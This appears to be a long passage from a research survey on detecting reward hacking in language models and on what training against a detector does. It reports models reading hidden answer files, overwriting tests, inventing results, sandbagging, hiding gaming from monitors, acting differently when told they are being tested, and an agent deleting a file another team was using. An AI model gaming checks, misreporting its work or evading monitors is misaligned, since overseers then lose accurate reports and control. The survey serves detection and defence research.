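Overthinking can raise the TRACE score even when the effort required stays the same. If the reward jumps from 0 to 1 once a fraction f of the reasoning is complete, the score, which is the area under the reward curve, is 1 − f. Suppose a model solves a problem in 100 tokens and then spends 20 tokens checking its answer. Then f is 0.83 and the score is 0.17. If training teaches the model to spend 300 tokens on checking, f falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 0.75, although the model still needs only 100 tokens to solve the problem. The TRACE paper suggests measuring this inflation on questions known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but it does not test this.

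Ordinary training may often have a similar effect. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, with no planted loophole. They measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning with

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JSD(pₖ‖p_T)

where T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability of the model's answer after the first k tokens, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two resulting yes-or-no distributions. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it started to reason.

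This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and ended below 0.1 on 18. To check that the reasoning was unnecessary, the team also trained models to answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant and uninformative, these models did as well as the ones that reasoned, or slightly better.

TRACE would not flag all 19 tasks, because a model that immediately settles on a wrong answer earns no reward. But wherever accuracy improved without help from the reasoning, the TRACE score should have risen. The higher score would be a false alarm if the developer only wanted correct answers, but not if the developer wanted reasoning that people can check.

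### Exploits that take work

Some exploits need a lot of reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made their leaked answers harder to use by replacing 12, for example, with 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn the exploit but eventually earned nearly full reward. The 72-billion-parameter monitor caught these cases because the models had to write out the calculation, but it did much worse when the prompt stated the answer directly. Reading the reasoning and cutting it short may therefore complement each other, although the team did not report TRACE scores for the harder hints.

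In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that gaming can increase with the amount of reasoning. The models they tested had to find a rule that explained why some trains travel east, such as "it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for each given train, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passed. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 cases of gaming came from the harder half of the tasks.

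One explanation is that the models first looked for a real rule and listed the trains when they could not find one. TRACE might still catch this, since listing trains takes almost no reasoning and a model forced to answer early might do it. TRACE would fail if the model discovered the loophole only late in its reasoning. Nobody could check, because the developer of GPT-5-mini does not release the model's reasoning.

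TRACE would fail more clearly on an exploit that consists of long computation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated that the primes must be near the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers around it until a sequence fitted. No early answer could have contained those primes, so the TRACE score would be low. The paper counts this as a hack because the model searched instead of using the number theory that the problem was meant to test.

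Such shortcuts seem to be common on hard problems. An automated judge found them in 2.2 percent of solutions to ordinary maths problems, 28.3 percent at Olympiad level and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. These rates are rough, because the judge found 61 percent of the hacks that experts had labelled, and the experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged legitimate. The category also includes guessing an answer from memory and checking it. This takes little work, so TRACE might well detect it.

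### Missing baselines and missing reasoning

TRACE's threshold assumes that the starting policy does not game. Suppose that 30 percent of its responses already exploit a loophole and score 0.95, while the rest score 0.25. The average, which sets the threshold, is then 0.46 instead of 0.25. TRACE would still flag the exploit that scores 0.95 but miss a subtler one that scores 0.4. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of trusted examples, or using a percentile of the starting policy's scores. In this example, any percentile above the 70th would fall among the gaming responses, so choosing one requires some idea of how common gaming already is.

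Memorised answers could raise the threshold in the same way, because a starting policy that has memorised a benchmark's answers would score highly on those questions before any training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gave models only part of a benchmark question and found that some Qwen models could complete it and supply the answer without reasoning. Llama and OLMo models showed no sign of this.

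Finally, some models write no reasoning to cut. In the coding task with the faulty verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip its chain of thought and immediately write a program containing "else", so the team left it out of the results. The nine-token responses in the research-forecasting run could not have been tested either. The disappearance of reasoning is easy to notice, but it is also ambiguous, because a model may stop reasoning when it no longer needs to.

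Measuring effort inside the network would avoid the need for written reasoning. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until the deeper layers. This share correlated strongly with accuracy on four maths and science benchmarks, and the TRACE paper mentions it as a possible alternative measure. The published tests cover accuracy, not gaming. They also measure effort over whole responses, so a model that copies an answer and writes a long, elaborate justification for it might still show high effort.

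## How the signals are tested, and how many false alarms they raise

To test a detector, researchers need runs already labeled as gaming or honest. Some researchers plant a loophole and record which runs use it, and others change or remove a loophole to see whether the model still succeeds. The rest have a language model or a person judge the runs. Each method misses some kinds of gaming, so a detector may do well in a test only because the test left out the hard cases.

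### Loopholes planted in text games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, from May 2026, adds loopholes to TextArena, a collection of text-based games. The model plays as usual but can also explore a small simulated file system containing things that would help it win. A program checks every command and flags the run if the model uses one of these aids. Twelve models played 21 games, with five runs per game and three rounds per run. The table gives the share of runs with at least one flag.

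| Loophole | What triggers the flag | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0% and 56.3% |
| Logical bug | Exploiting a mistake in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% and 50% |
| Opponent's prompt | Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% and 60% |
| Opponent's input | Adding text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% and 31.4% |

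The average rate over the four loopholes was 17.2 percent, with individual models ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate on one loophole did not reliably predict its rate on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, read the hidden solution in 1.8 percent of runs but exploited the bug in 36 percent. Only five games had a bug, so the 36 percent is probably 9 of 25 runs.

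Most models gamed more when the games were harder. In a separate test with ten rounds of Wordle per run, a model that read the solution in one round almost always did so again in later rounds. Ten flagged rounds from one run are therefore closer to one example of gaming than to ten, so an estimate of a detector's accuracy based on them would be less certain than one based on rounds from ten separate runs.

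The flags record what a model did, but not why. A model might open a file while exploring, and a weak one might trigger the bug by accident. The method also assumes that the original game has no flaws, because the program counts exploiting any unplanted flaw as legitimate play.

### What planted loopholes leave out

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used the same method on 89 coding tasks. They added a folder called "admin" that contained the reference solution and the tests, and recorded every access to those files. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that included the full reference solution. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without the file. Reading the file counts as gaming, although the notice in the folder describes the files without forbidding anyone to read them. Some users would object to what Opus did,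 while others expect a coding agent to read everything in the project.

How often models game also depends on the loophole. Roth and colleagues ran four models on two other benchmarks. Each model gamed 78 to 100 percent of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2 percent of the programming problems in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). GLM-5.2 gamed most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench.

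Planted loopholes are usually simple, partly because researchers need enough cases to study. In the text games, models gamed less when the solution was harder to find. A model can read a file in the "admin" folder with a single command, which suits a signal such as TRACE. An exploit that takes hours of work would be a harder test, but few runs would contain one.

Some models also behave differently when they are told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a task with a planted shortcut, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. The rates for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, were 57 and 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the results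 very tentative.

In an earlier study, by contrast, making audits more realistic did not significantly change the rate of gaming. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave an automated auditing tool real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised the audits' score for how well they pass for real use from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The study dates from March, eight months before Fable 5.2, so awareness of tests may matter more for newer models.

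### Falsified hints

The experiments on TRACE and gradient fingerprints labelled many responses as gaming because the model failed once the leaked answer was wrong. This tests for gaming more directly than checking whether the model opened a file, but researchers have to know where the leak is.

Chance can also produce wrong labels. Suppose an honest model solves a problem 60 percent of the time. If it gets one new attempt with the wrong hint, the test will label it as gaming 40 percent of the time. Giving it ten attempts and labeling it as gaming only if all ten fail almost eliminates this error. But a gaming model that can solve the problem 10 percent of the time would then have a 65 percent chance of passing as honest. A model might also notice that the hint is wrong and do the work itself, even though it would have copied a correct hint.

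*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that needs only the log of a single run. It searches the log for the computation or file that each answer came from. The check flagged gaming on 14 tasks for a Sonnet model and 49 for a GPT Sol model, and review upheld all 63 verdicts. In 55 of them, the agent had written down a required result that had no source in the run. The check would miss an agent that ran a real program written to exploit the grader.

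### Labels from language models and people

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) released one of the largest collections of labelled gaming, with 3,632 gaming runs and 2,352 honest ones. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes the labelling process. Three models received 1,860 tasks with instructions to get past the verifier without solving them. They succeeded in 4,848 runs, and a language-model judge classified 75 percent of those as gaming. People then checked the first 49 environments in which the judge had identified gaming, and found no false positives.

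That check covers only the runs that the judge labelled as gaming. Exploits that the judge mistook for legitimate solutions are missing from the set of gaming cases. If another language model is later tested as a detector on this set, its recall is measured only on exploits that a language model has already recognised, and is likely to be higher than it would be on all exploits.

A second judge is only a limited check on the first. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its Claude and GPT judges agreed on between 87 and 98 percent of runs, depending on the agent. Like agreement between reward models, this does not reveal errors that both judges make. Testing only on the runs where they agree also removes the hardest cases.

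Judges can share the perspective of the agent they are reviewing. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol often did so uncritically when it reviewed transcripts. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that judges that read one run at a time miss failures visible only across several runs. A judge given a list of exploits to look for, like GPT-4 in the InfoRM experiments, may miss exploits that are not on the list.

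People make some of the same mistakes. When peralice skimmed the few Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so plausible that the grader seemed wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported. Gabor and colleagues checked language-model judges against human review and found the judges highly effective in unambiguous cases. This leaves open how well the judges do in ambiguous cases, where human labels are also least reliable.

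### How often current models game

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker's test for reward hacking gives a rate of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

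Not every new model has a low rate. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 percent, both from November. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one of them, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

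Other measurements give very different figures:

- Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, reports an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction not to cheat, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, often by searching the internet for published solutions. Earlier audits of similar tasks had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs.
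- Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2 percent contained a severe case of overstating success, and about 2 percent a severe case of evading monitoring. These overlap with specification gaming but are not the same thing.
- On peralice's own benchmark of planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's test.

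A developer therefore can't look up a model's rate of gaming and apply it to a new task. A rate of a few percent or less seems plausible for a recent OpenAI or Anthropic model doing ordinary work, but the rate could be far higher on a task with an easy shortcut.

### The same detector at different rates

Suppose a detector catches a share r of gaming runs and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones. If a share p of all runs are gaming, its precision is

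rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The table shows what happens over 10,000 runs if r is 80 percent and f is 5 percent.

| Gaming runs | Where this rate occurs | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gray Swan | 5,024 | 186 | 96% |
| 30% | Illustration | 2,400 | 350 | 87% |
| 17.2% | Average in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | 1,376 | 414 | 77% |
| 4.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, Gray Swan | 328 | 480 | 41% |
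| 1% | Illustration | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan | 64 | 496 | 11% |

The detector is equally good in every row. When 1 percent of runs involve gaming, six out of seven alarms are false because there are 99 honest runs for every gaming run.

Many of the results for individual signals come from tests where gaming was common. For example, when Akter and colleagues tested their full system, about 17 percent of the responses were gaming. The results imply that the system flagged about 6 percent of the honest responses. If only 1 percent of responses were gaming, its precision (the share of flagged responses that are gaming) would fall from about 72 to 11 percent. AUROC does not reflect this drop because it does not depend on the rate of gaming.

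If 1 percent of runs involve specification gaming, a detector that catches 80 percent of them must flag no more than 0.8 percent of honest runs for at least half of its alarms to be correct. Few tests include enough honest runs to show that a detector meets this limit. A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 honest runs could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above 0.8 percent would take about 370 honest runs without an alarm.

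Label errors also matter more when gaming is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are gaming and all 100 are labelled correctly, but 1 percent of the honest runs are also labelled as gaming. Then 199 runs would carry the gaming label, and a perfect detector would appear to miss about half of them.

### Monitors that know what to look for

Language models used as monitors still raise false alarms when they are given a description of the likely exploits. Hall and Thompson tested five models this way on agent logs that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the best monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

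The OpenTools news article *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 detects 98 percent of reward hacking. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so three in five alarms are false despite the high detection rate. The two figures are consistent if gaming is rare. At a recall of 98 percent, 2,000 catches imply about 2,040 gaming runs, and at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, 3,000 false alarms imply 60,000 honest runs. Gaming would then make up about 3.3 percent of all runs.

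Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are more useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is than for catching every case. If a monitor flags a share a of all runs, the share that are really gaming is

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

If a monitor with a recall of 98 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent flags 8 percent of runs, the estimated gaming rate is 3.2 percent, although nobody knows which of the flagged runs are gaming. The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 4 percent and the monitor flagged the same share of runs, the estimate would be 4.3 percent.

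Results on other data are weaker. The monitor in *RH-Detect* (2026) receives examples of what to look for, such as tampering with tests and flattering evaluators. Its AUROC, averaged over several sources of transcripts, was 86 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to about 90 percent.

Much of a monitor's success can come from what the agent writes about its own actions. On the Terminal Wrench data, removing the agents' reasoning lowered a language-model judge's AUROC from 97 to 92 percent, which sounds like a small loss. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, set out the share of gaming runs caught at a false-positive rate of 5 percent:

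| What the judge could read | AUROC | Gaming runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction to cheat | 97% | 82% |
| Reasoning reworded to remove mentions of cheating, instruction removed | 95% | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 92% | 44% |

The fall from 82 to 44 percent exaggerates the value of the reasoning, because the first judge could also see the instruction to cheat. Comparing 62 with 44 percent is fairer, but the middle row is also flawed, because Belenky and colleagues found that about a third of the reworded transcripts still seemed to refer to the agent's assignment as an attacker.

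They also trained a small network on the labels, which caught 83 percent of the gaming in transcripts without such references. The judge caught 71 percent in that comparison, and they estimate that it cost thousands of times more per run. A version of the network that learned only from actions and their results caught 23 percent. The gaming runs it missed mostly contained commands for listing and searching files, which honest agents also use.

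All the honest runs in the judge's test succeeded. Real logs also contain honest failures, in which an agent may try odd workarounds or report more progress than it made. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) counts false alarms separately for honest successes and honest failures, and its main target for an acceptable monitor allowed false alarms on up to 20 percent of honest failures. A monitor close to that limit would raise far more false alarms on logs with many failures than the Terminal Wrench results suggest.

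### Reviewing alarms and setting thresholds

Someone has to look at the alarms. If each takes 20 minutes to review, the detector in the first table of precision figures would cost 23 minutes of work per real case when 30 percent of runs are gaming, and 2.4 hours when 1 percent are. What the reviewer examines depends on the signal:

| Signal | What a reviewer examines |
|---|---|
| Unusually high score | The few highest-scoring outputs, often by running them again |
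| Sudden change | Samples from just before and just after the jump |
| Departure from other agents | The most distinctive actions (a dozen at most in the three Hodoscope cases) |
| Disagreement between evaluators | The disputed response, often with an expert in its subject |
| Gradient clusters | 32 responses per checkpoint |
| Reward with little reasoning | The prompt and the verifier, to find out why an early answer was enough |

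Large investigations already delegate much of this work to language models. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, found it infeasible to review every transcript by hand and used language models to search for cheating. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. That is about $300 for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, though the money also paid for work on other evidence.

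A developer without labels can still control the number of alarms. The simplest rule is to review as many of the highest-ranked runs as time allows. Another is to set a threshold that flags 5 percent of reference runs, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5 percent if the reference is clean and future honest runs resemble it. If 20 of 1,000 reference runs are gaming and have high scores, the threshold will flag only 30 of the 980 honest runs, or 3 percent. If there are 60 such gaming runs, the threshold falls among them and the detector misses some gaming, as can happen with TRACE. Neither rule measures recall. The developer can estimate it by planting loopholes, but the estimate will probably be too high if they are easier to spot than real exploits.

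Developers can also reduce false alarms by combining signals. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, describes a process in which reviewers look more closely at cases with unusual tool use or high reward for little work. They confirm a case only if they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Otherwise, they leave it open for a person to decide.

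Suppose two signals each have a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and their errors are independent. Flagging a run only when it triggers both lowers the recall to 64 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.25 percent. If 1 percent of runs are gaming, precision, the share of flagged runs that are gaming, rises from 14 to 72 percent. But unusual honest behaviour may well trigger two signals at once, as AlphaGo's move 37 would have. If 2 percent of honest runs triggered both, precision would be only 24 percent.

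## What happens when training pushes against a signal

A detector's precision and recall describe its performance on policies that have not been trained against it. Once developers act on its readings, training may change the policy in ways that make those readings less informative. The risk is suppression, in which the signal falls without a drop in gaming.

### Four uses of a signal

The mildest use of a signal is to report it without changing the training. The policy then learns exactly as it would have without the detector, so the signal stays as informative as it was.

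Developers can also use a signal to stop a run or choose a checkpoint. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping early when the share of outliers in InfoRM's representation rises. Selecting checkpoints this way puts a little pressure on the signal, because a checkpoint can have a low reading if its gaming happens to be hard to detect. But choosing one of 20 checkpoints uses at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of information from the signal.

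A third use is to filter the training data by dropping flagged responses. Gaming that passes the filter keeps its full reward. One round of filtering is much like choosing a checkpoint. Filtering at every step of reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the signal, because each round influences the responses that the next round filters.

The strongest use of a signal in training is as a penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the signal's reading from the reward. Each run in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments had 400 steps of 256 responses, so 102,400 readings could influence the policy.

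The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an example to show why it matters whether a developer uses a test to discard models or to train them. Suppose 10 percent of training runs produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails will end up with an aligned one half the time, because 9 percent of runs produce an aligned model that passes and 9 percent produce a misaligned model that passes. Now suppose that a small change is enough to make any misaligned model pass. If the developer penalises failing the test during training, training will probably make that change, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10 percent. The first result follows from Bayes' rule, but the second is a guess about how training behaves, as the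 post acknowledges.

### Why a penalty also rewards gaming that is harder to detect

Training with the signal as a penalty maximises r − λs, where r is the proxy reward, s is the detector's reading and λ sets the penalty's strength. If λ is 5 and the average reading falls by 0.2, the policy gains 1 point of reward, whether it games less or games in a way that the detector misses.

In the coding task used by Wong and colleagues, subtracting points when a monitor raises an alarm can make honest work score higher than gaming. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, which the model can also pass by overwriting them. If the monitor flags 90 percent of gamed attempts and 10 percent of honest ones, and each alarm deducts 3 points, gaming earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3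 = 1.25.

This holds only while the monitor catches more than 75 percent of the gaming the policy produces. If its recall falls to 70 percent, gaming earns 1.4 and becomes the better choice again. On easier problems, honest attempts succeed 90 percent of the time and earn 2.9, so the monitor needs to catch only 20 percent of gaming. Whether a penalty deters gaming therefore depends on the reward for honest work as well as the monitor's recall.

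Some penalties also act directly on the model's internal state. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate the two effects. If π(y) is the probability of a response y and s(y) is its reading, the gradient of the average penalty is

E[s(y) · ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

When training penalizes a detector's score, the gradient can have two terms. The first changes how often the policy writes each response. The second changes the detector's score for the same response, and it appears only when the detector reads the activations of the model being trained and the developer lets gradients flow through the score. This second term directly trains the model to suppress the signal, because it lowers the score without making the response less likely.

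### Whether a lower reading has to cost reward

A penalty on a signal reliably stops gaming only if no policy can lower the signal's reading while keeping what it gained from gaming. Whether such a policy exists varies by signal, and the answer for each signal depends on some assumptions. Even where one exists, training may not find it.

**Distance from a trusted policy** comes closest to staying reliable when training pushes against it. The bound on occupancy distance holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including the proxy reward. If a penalty keeps the distance to 0.1, gaming can't raise the policy's reward more than 0.1 above the reference policy's. The same limit applies to genuine improvement. This guarantee assumes that the reference policy does not game, that the reward is bounded, and that the developer measures the distance accurately. The second assumption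 fails for reward models with heavy-tailed errors, and the third is uncertain when another network estimates the distance. Comparing the policy with other agents gives no such guarantee, because the difference disappears if they all learn the same exploit.

A model can't lower an unusually high score without losing reward, because the score is the reward. But it can still gain reward by gaming the task up to the threshold where a penalty starts. If honest work scores at most 3 and the penalty starts at 4, an exploit can score 1 more than honest work. In a pass/fail task, the threshold has no effect.

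The **sudden change** signal measures how much behaviour changes per step, whereas the reward depends on the behaviour itself. In the simple selection equation, the exploit's share rises by at most s/4 per step, where s is the exploit's advantage. Cutting s from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers that maximum from 1.25 to 0.25 percentage points, but the exploit still takes over eventually. Training can therefore lower the reading and lose only the reward forgone through delay. Comparing the policy with a fixed early checkpoint would avoid this problem by measuring how far behaviour has moved since that checkpoint.

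**Disagreement between evaluators** can fall while reward rises. Suppose an exploit adds 5 points to the score of every evaluator that it fools, and five evaluators would otherwise agree:

| Evaluators fooled | Rise in average score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

A penalty on disagreement most favors the case in the last row, where every member of the panel makes the same error, and this error cannot be detected from the scores alone. Lowering disagreement necessarily lowers reward only if no exploit earns a high score from every member. Whole ensembles have rewarded lists and long summaries, which suggests that such exploits often exist.

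**Activations and gradients** respond to this pressure differently depending on which network the detector reads. If it reads a frozen network, such as InfoRM's reward model, the policy can lower the reading only by producing different text, which may still game the specification. If it reads the policy itself, training can also lower the reading by changing how the policy represents the same text. This need not reduce the reward, which depends only on the text.

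A model may also be able to lower its score for **reward earned with little reasoning** without losing reward on its final answer, because ordinary training doesn't reward the early answers that TRACE tests. Penalizing a high TRACE score could harm honest work by discouraging models from checking their answers, since long checks raise the score.

### Exploits outside the detector's range

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that penalising signs of gaming in the chain of thought can leave the gaming in place and make the reasoning less revealing, as Wong and colleagues summarise.

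Another experiment used a monitor that was known to miss some exploits. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task in which a model can also change the test that checks its answer. Their monitor flagged every response that replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other exploit. Before reinforcement learning, the model gamed the task 4.7 percent of the time, and the monitor could detect a little under half of those cases.

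Without any intervention, the model learned to use the detectable exploit in most responses. With a penalty, it completely stopped using that exploit but used one the monitor could not detect in about 26 percent of responses, up from 1.6 percent at the start. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the gaming was gone, but a separate test not used in training revealed that some remained.

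In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, filtering flagged responses had the same effect as a penalty. In one task, the model answered simple questions and got a small bonus for using any of four filler words. The monitor detected three of the words, and the penalised model learned to use the fourth consistently.

Ward and colleagues propose a remedy called GRAFT, which leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide where the model stores what it learns:

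1. Add two sets of new parameters to the model, called "retain" and "forget".
2. When the monitor flags a response, update only the forget parameters, at double strength.
3. When it does not, update both sets.
4. Also train the model on a separate task without loopholes, with the forget parameters switched off.
5. After training, delete the forget parameters.

On Countdown-Code, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38 percent of responses before the deletion. Afterwards it hardly gamed at all, and its solve rate on a version without loopholes was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. In a control run that updated both sets on every response, the model still gamed about 22 percent of the time after the deletion, so the gain came mostly from separating the updates.

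One likely reason is that the detectable exploit kept earning reward during training, so the policy had little to gain from finding another. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some toy tasks where the policy used undetectable exploits throughout.

The experiment does not show how often penalties fail in practice, because the team chose tasks where penalties fail. GRAFT also has limitations. If the policy comes to game every response, it has no honest responses left to learn from. When the detector flags an honest response by mistake, that response updates only parameters that the developer will delete, so a detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate would discard what the policy learned from about 5 percent of its honest responses.

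### How hard to push

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each setting, so their results depend less on chance. On the coding task, they penalised responses flagged by a language-model judge or by a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The model still gamed the task in most of these runs. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy worked as well or better, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors made random errors, so there was no pattern for the model to learn.

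In the runs with probes, the policy changed in two stages. It first moved towards gaming that the probe had misclassified from the start. Later, after gaming had become common, the policy's internal representation of the same text shifted, which lowered the probe's scores. No gradients flowed through the probe, so an ordinary penalty on the reward was enough to cause this.

Weak penalties did not stop the gaming, and strong ones caused other problems. Across settings, gaming became less common as the monitor's share of the reward grew (a correlation of −0.65), but the probe's scores also drifted further (−0.24). In 40 percent of runs with a double-strength penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model degenerated until it gave only wrong answers. Filtering flagged responses prevented the drift in the probe's scores but did not always prevent gaming, and it did not help with the judges.

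The team then reduced gaming on a medical chat task and a biography task by lowering the alarm threshold, using easier problems, and either choosing a stronger judge or, for probes, replacing the penalty with filtering. In medical chat, where the exploit was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, gaming fell by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, where the exploit was inventing facts, the improved judge reduced gaming by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9.

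Easier problems led to less gaming, which is consistent with the incentives the rewards create. On the coding task, every unmonitored run on the hard problems ended in gaming, compared with 60 percent on the easy ones.

Fel and colleagues had more success with a penalty. Qwen3.5-9B had to find a target number and could read it from a forbidden file. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates. Penalties based on internal scores nearly ended this, and honest solutions rose to between 96 and 98 percent of attempts. Filtering out every attempt that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. The penalty had an easy alternative to push the policy towards, because the model could also get full reward honestly by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Some people would call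 that gaming too.

The file log showed whether the model had gamed, so the result did not depend on the detector. When gradients flowed through the detector's score, its balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two classes) fell from 98 to 57 percent. In the other variants it stayed between 87 and 90 percent. A new probe, trained on labelled examples after the run, reached 97 to 98 percent in every case.

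Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a similar difference. When they used their frozen internal monitor to lower the reward of flagged responses, gaming stayed near zero in three runs of 720 steps. Fixed rules that checked the final answers confirmed this, and the share of honest solutions to new problems rose. The monitor still detected nearly all of a set of known gaming responses. When they instead trained the model directly to lower the monitor's score, the monitor no longer flagged those same responses by the end of training.

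These successes came from detectors whose developers knew what to look for. One probe was trained on examples of the forbidden action, and the frozen monitor was trained on labelled exploits. The new probe that restored accuracy also needed labels. A developer who does not know the exploit has no such data, so suppression may be more likely with the signals that depend least on it.

### Pressure that improved the outcome

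InfoRM's distance and the gradient fingerprints can be used without knowing the exploit in advance, and training with them gave better results in some tests. It is hard to judge whether anything other than the signal confirmed the improvement.

Miao and colleagues subtracted a multiple of InfoRM's Mahalanobis distance from the reward, which discouraged responses unlike those of the supervised model. GPT-4 then compared the resulting Llama 2 7B model with one trained on InfoRM without the penalty:

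| Test set | Penalty won | Tied | Penalty lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28.2% | 47.6% | 24.2% |
| Harmlessness | 39.2% | 44.5% | 16.3% |

The penalised model won 54 percent of the helpfulness comparisons and 71 percent of the harmlessness ones, excluding ties. The gain was larger on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone had left some gaming. In a separate test with fewer harmlessness prompts in training, which should produce less gaming, the model's lead on harmlessness narrowed to 28.5 percent wins against 19.8 percent losses.

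GPT-4 did not supply the training reward, so its judgments are partly independent of the signal. But GPT-4 is also a language model and may share errors with the reward model, and Miao and colleagues had no better measure of true quality. They also report that the penalty kept the share of outliers low, but this is not independent evidence because the outlier test uses the same distance that training penalized.

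Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT, the gradient-fingerprint method, with a more independent measure. They stopped reinforcement learning before gaming took over, collected responses with correct final answers, and used different filters to choose which ones to fine-tune on. For maths and code, they measured true accuracy with a wrong hint, as in the detection tests. For logic, they measured accuracy on new questions.

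| Training | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
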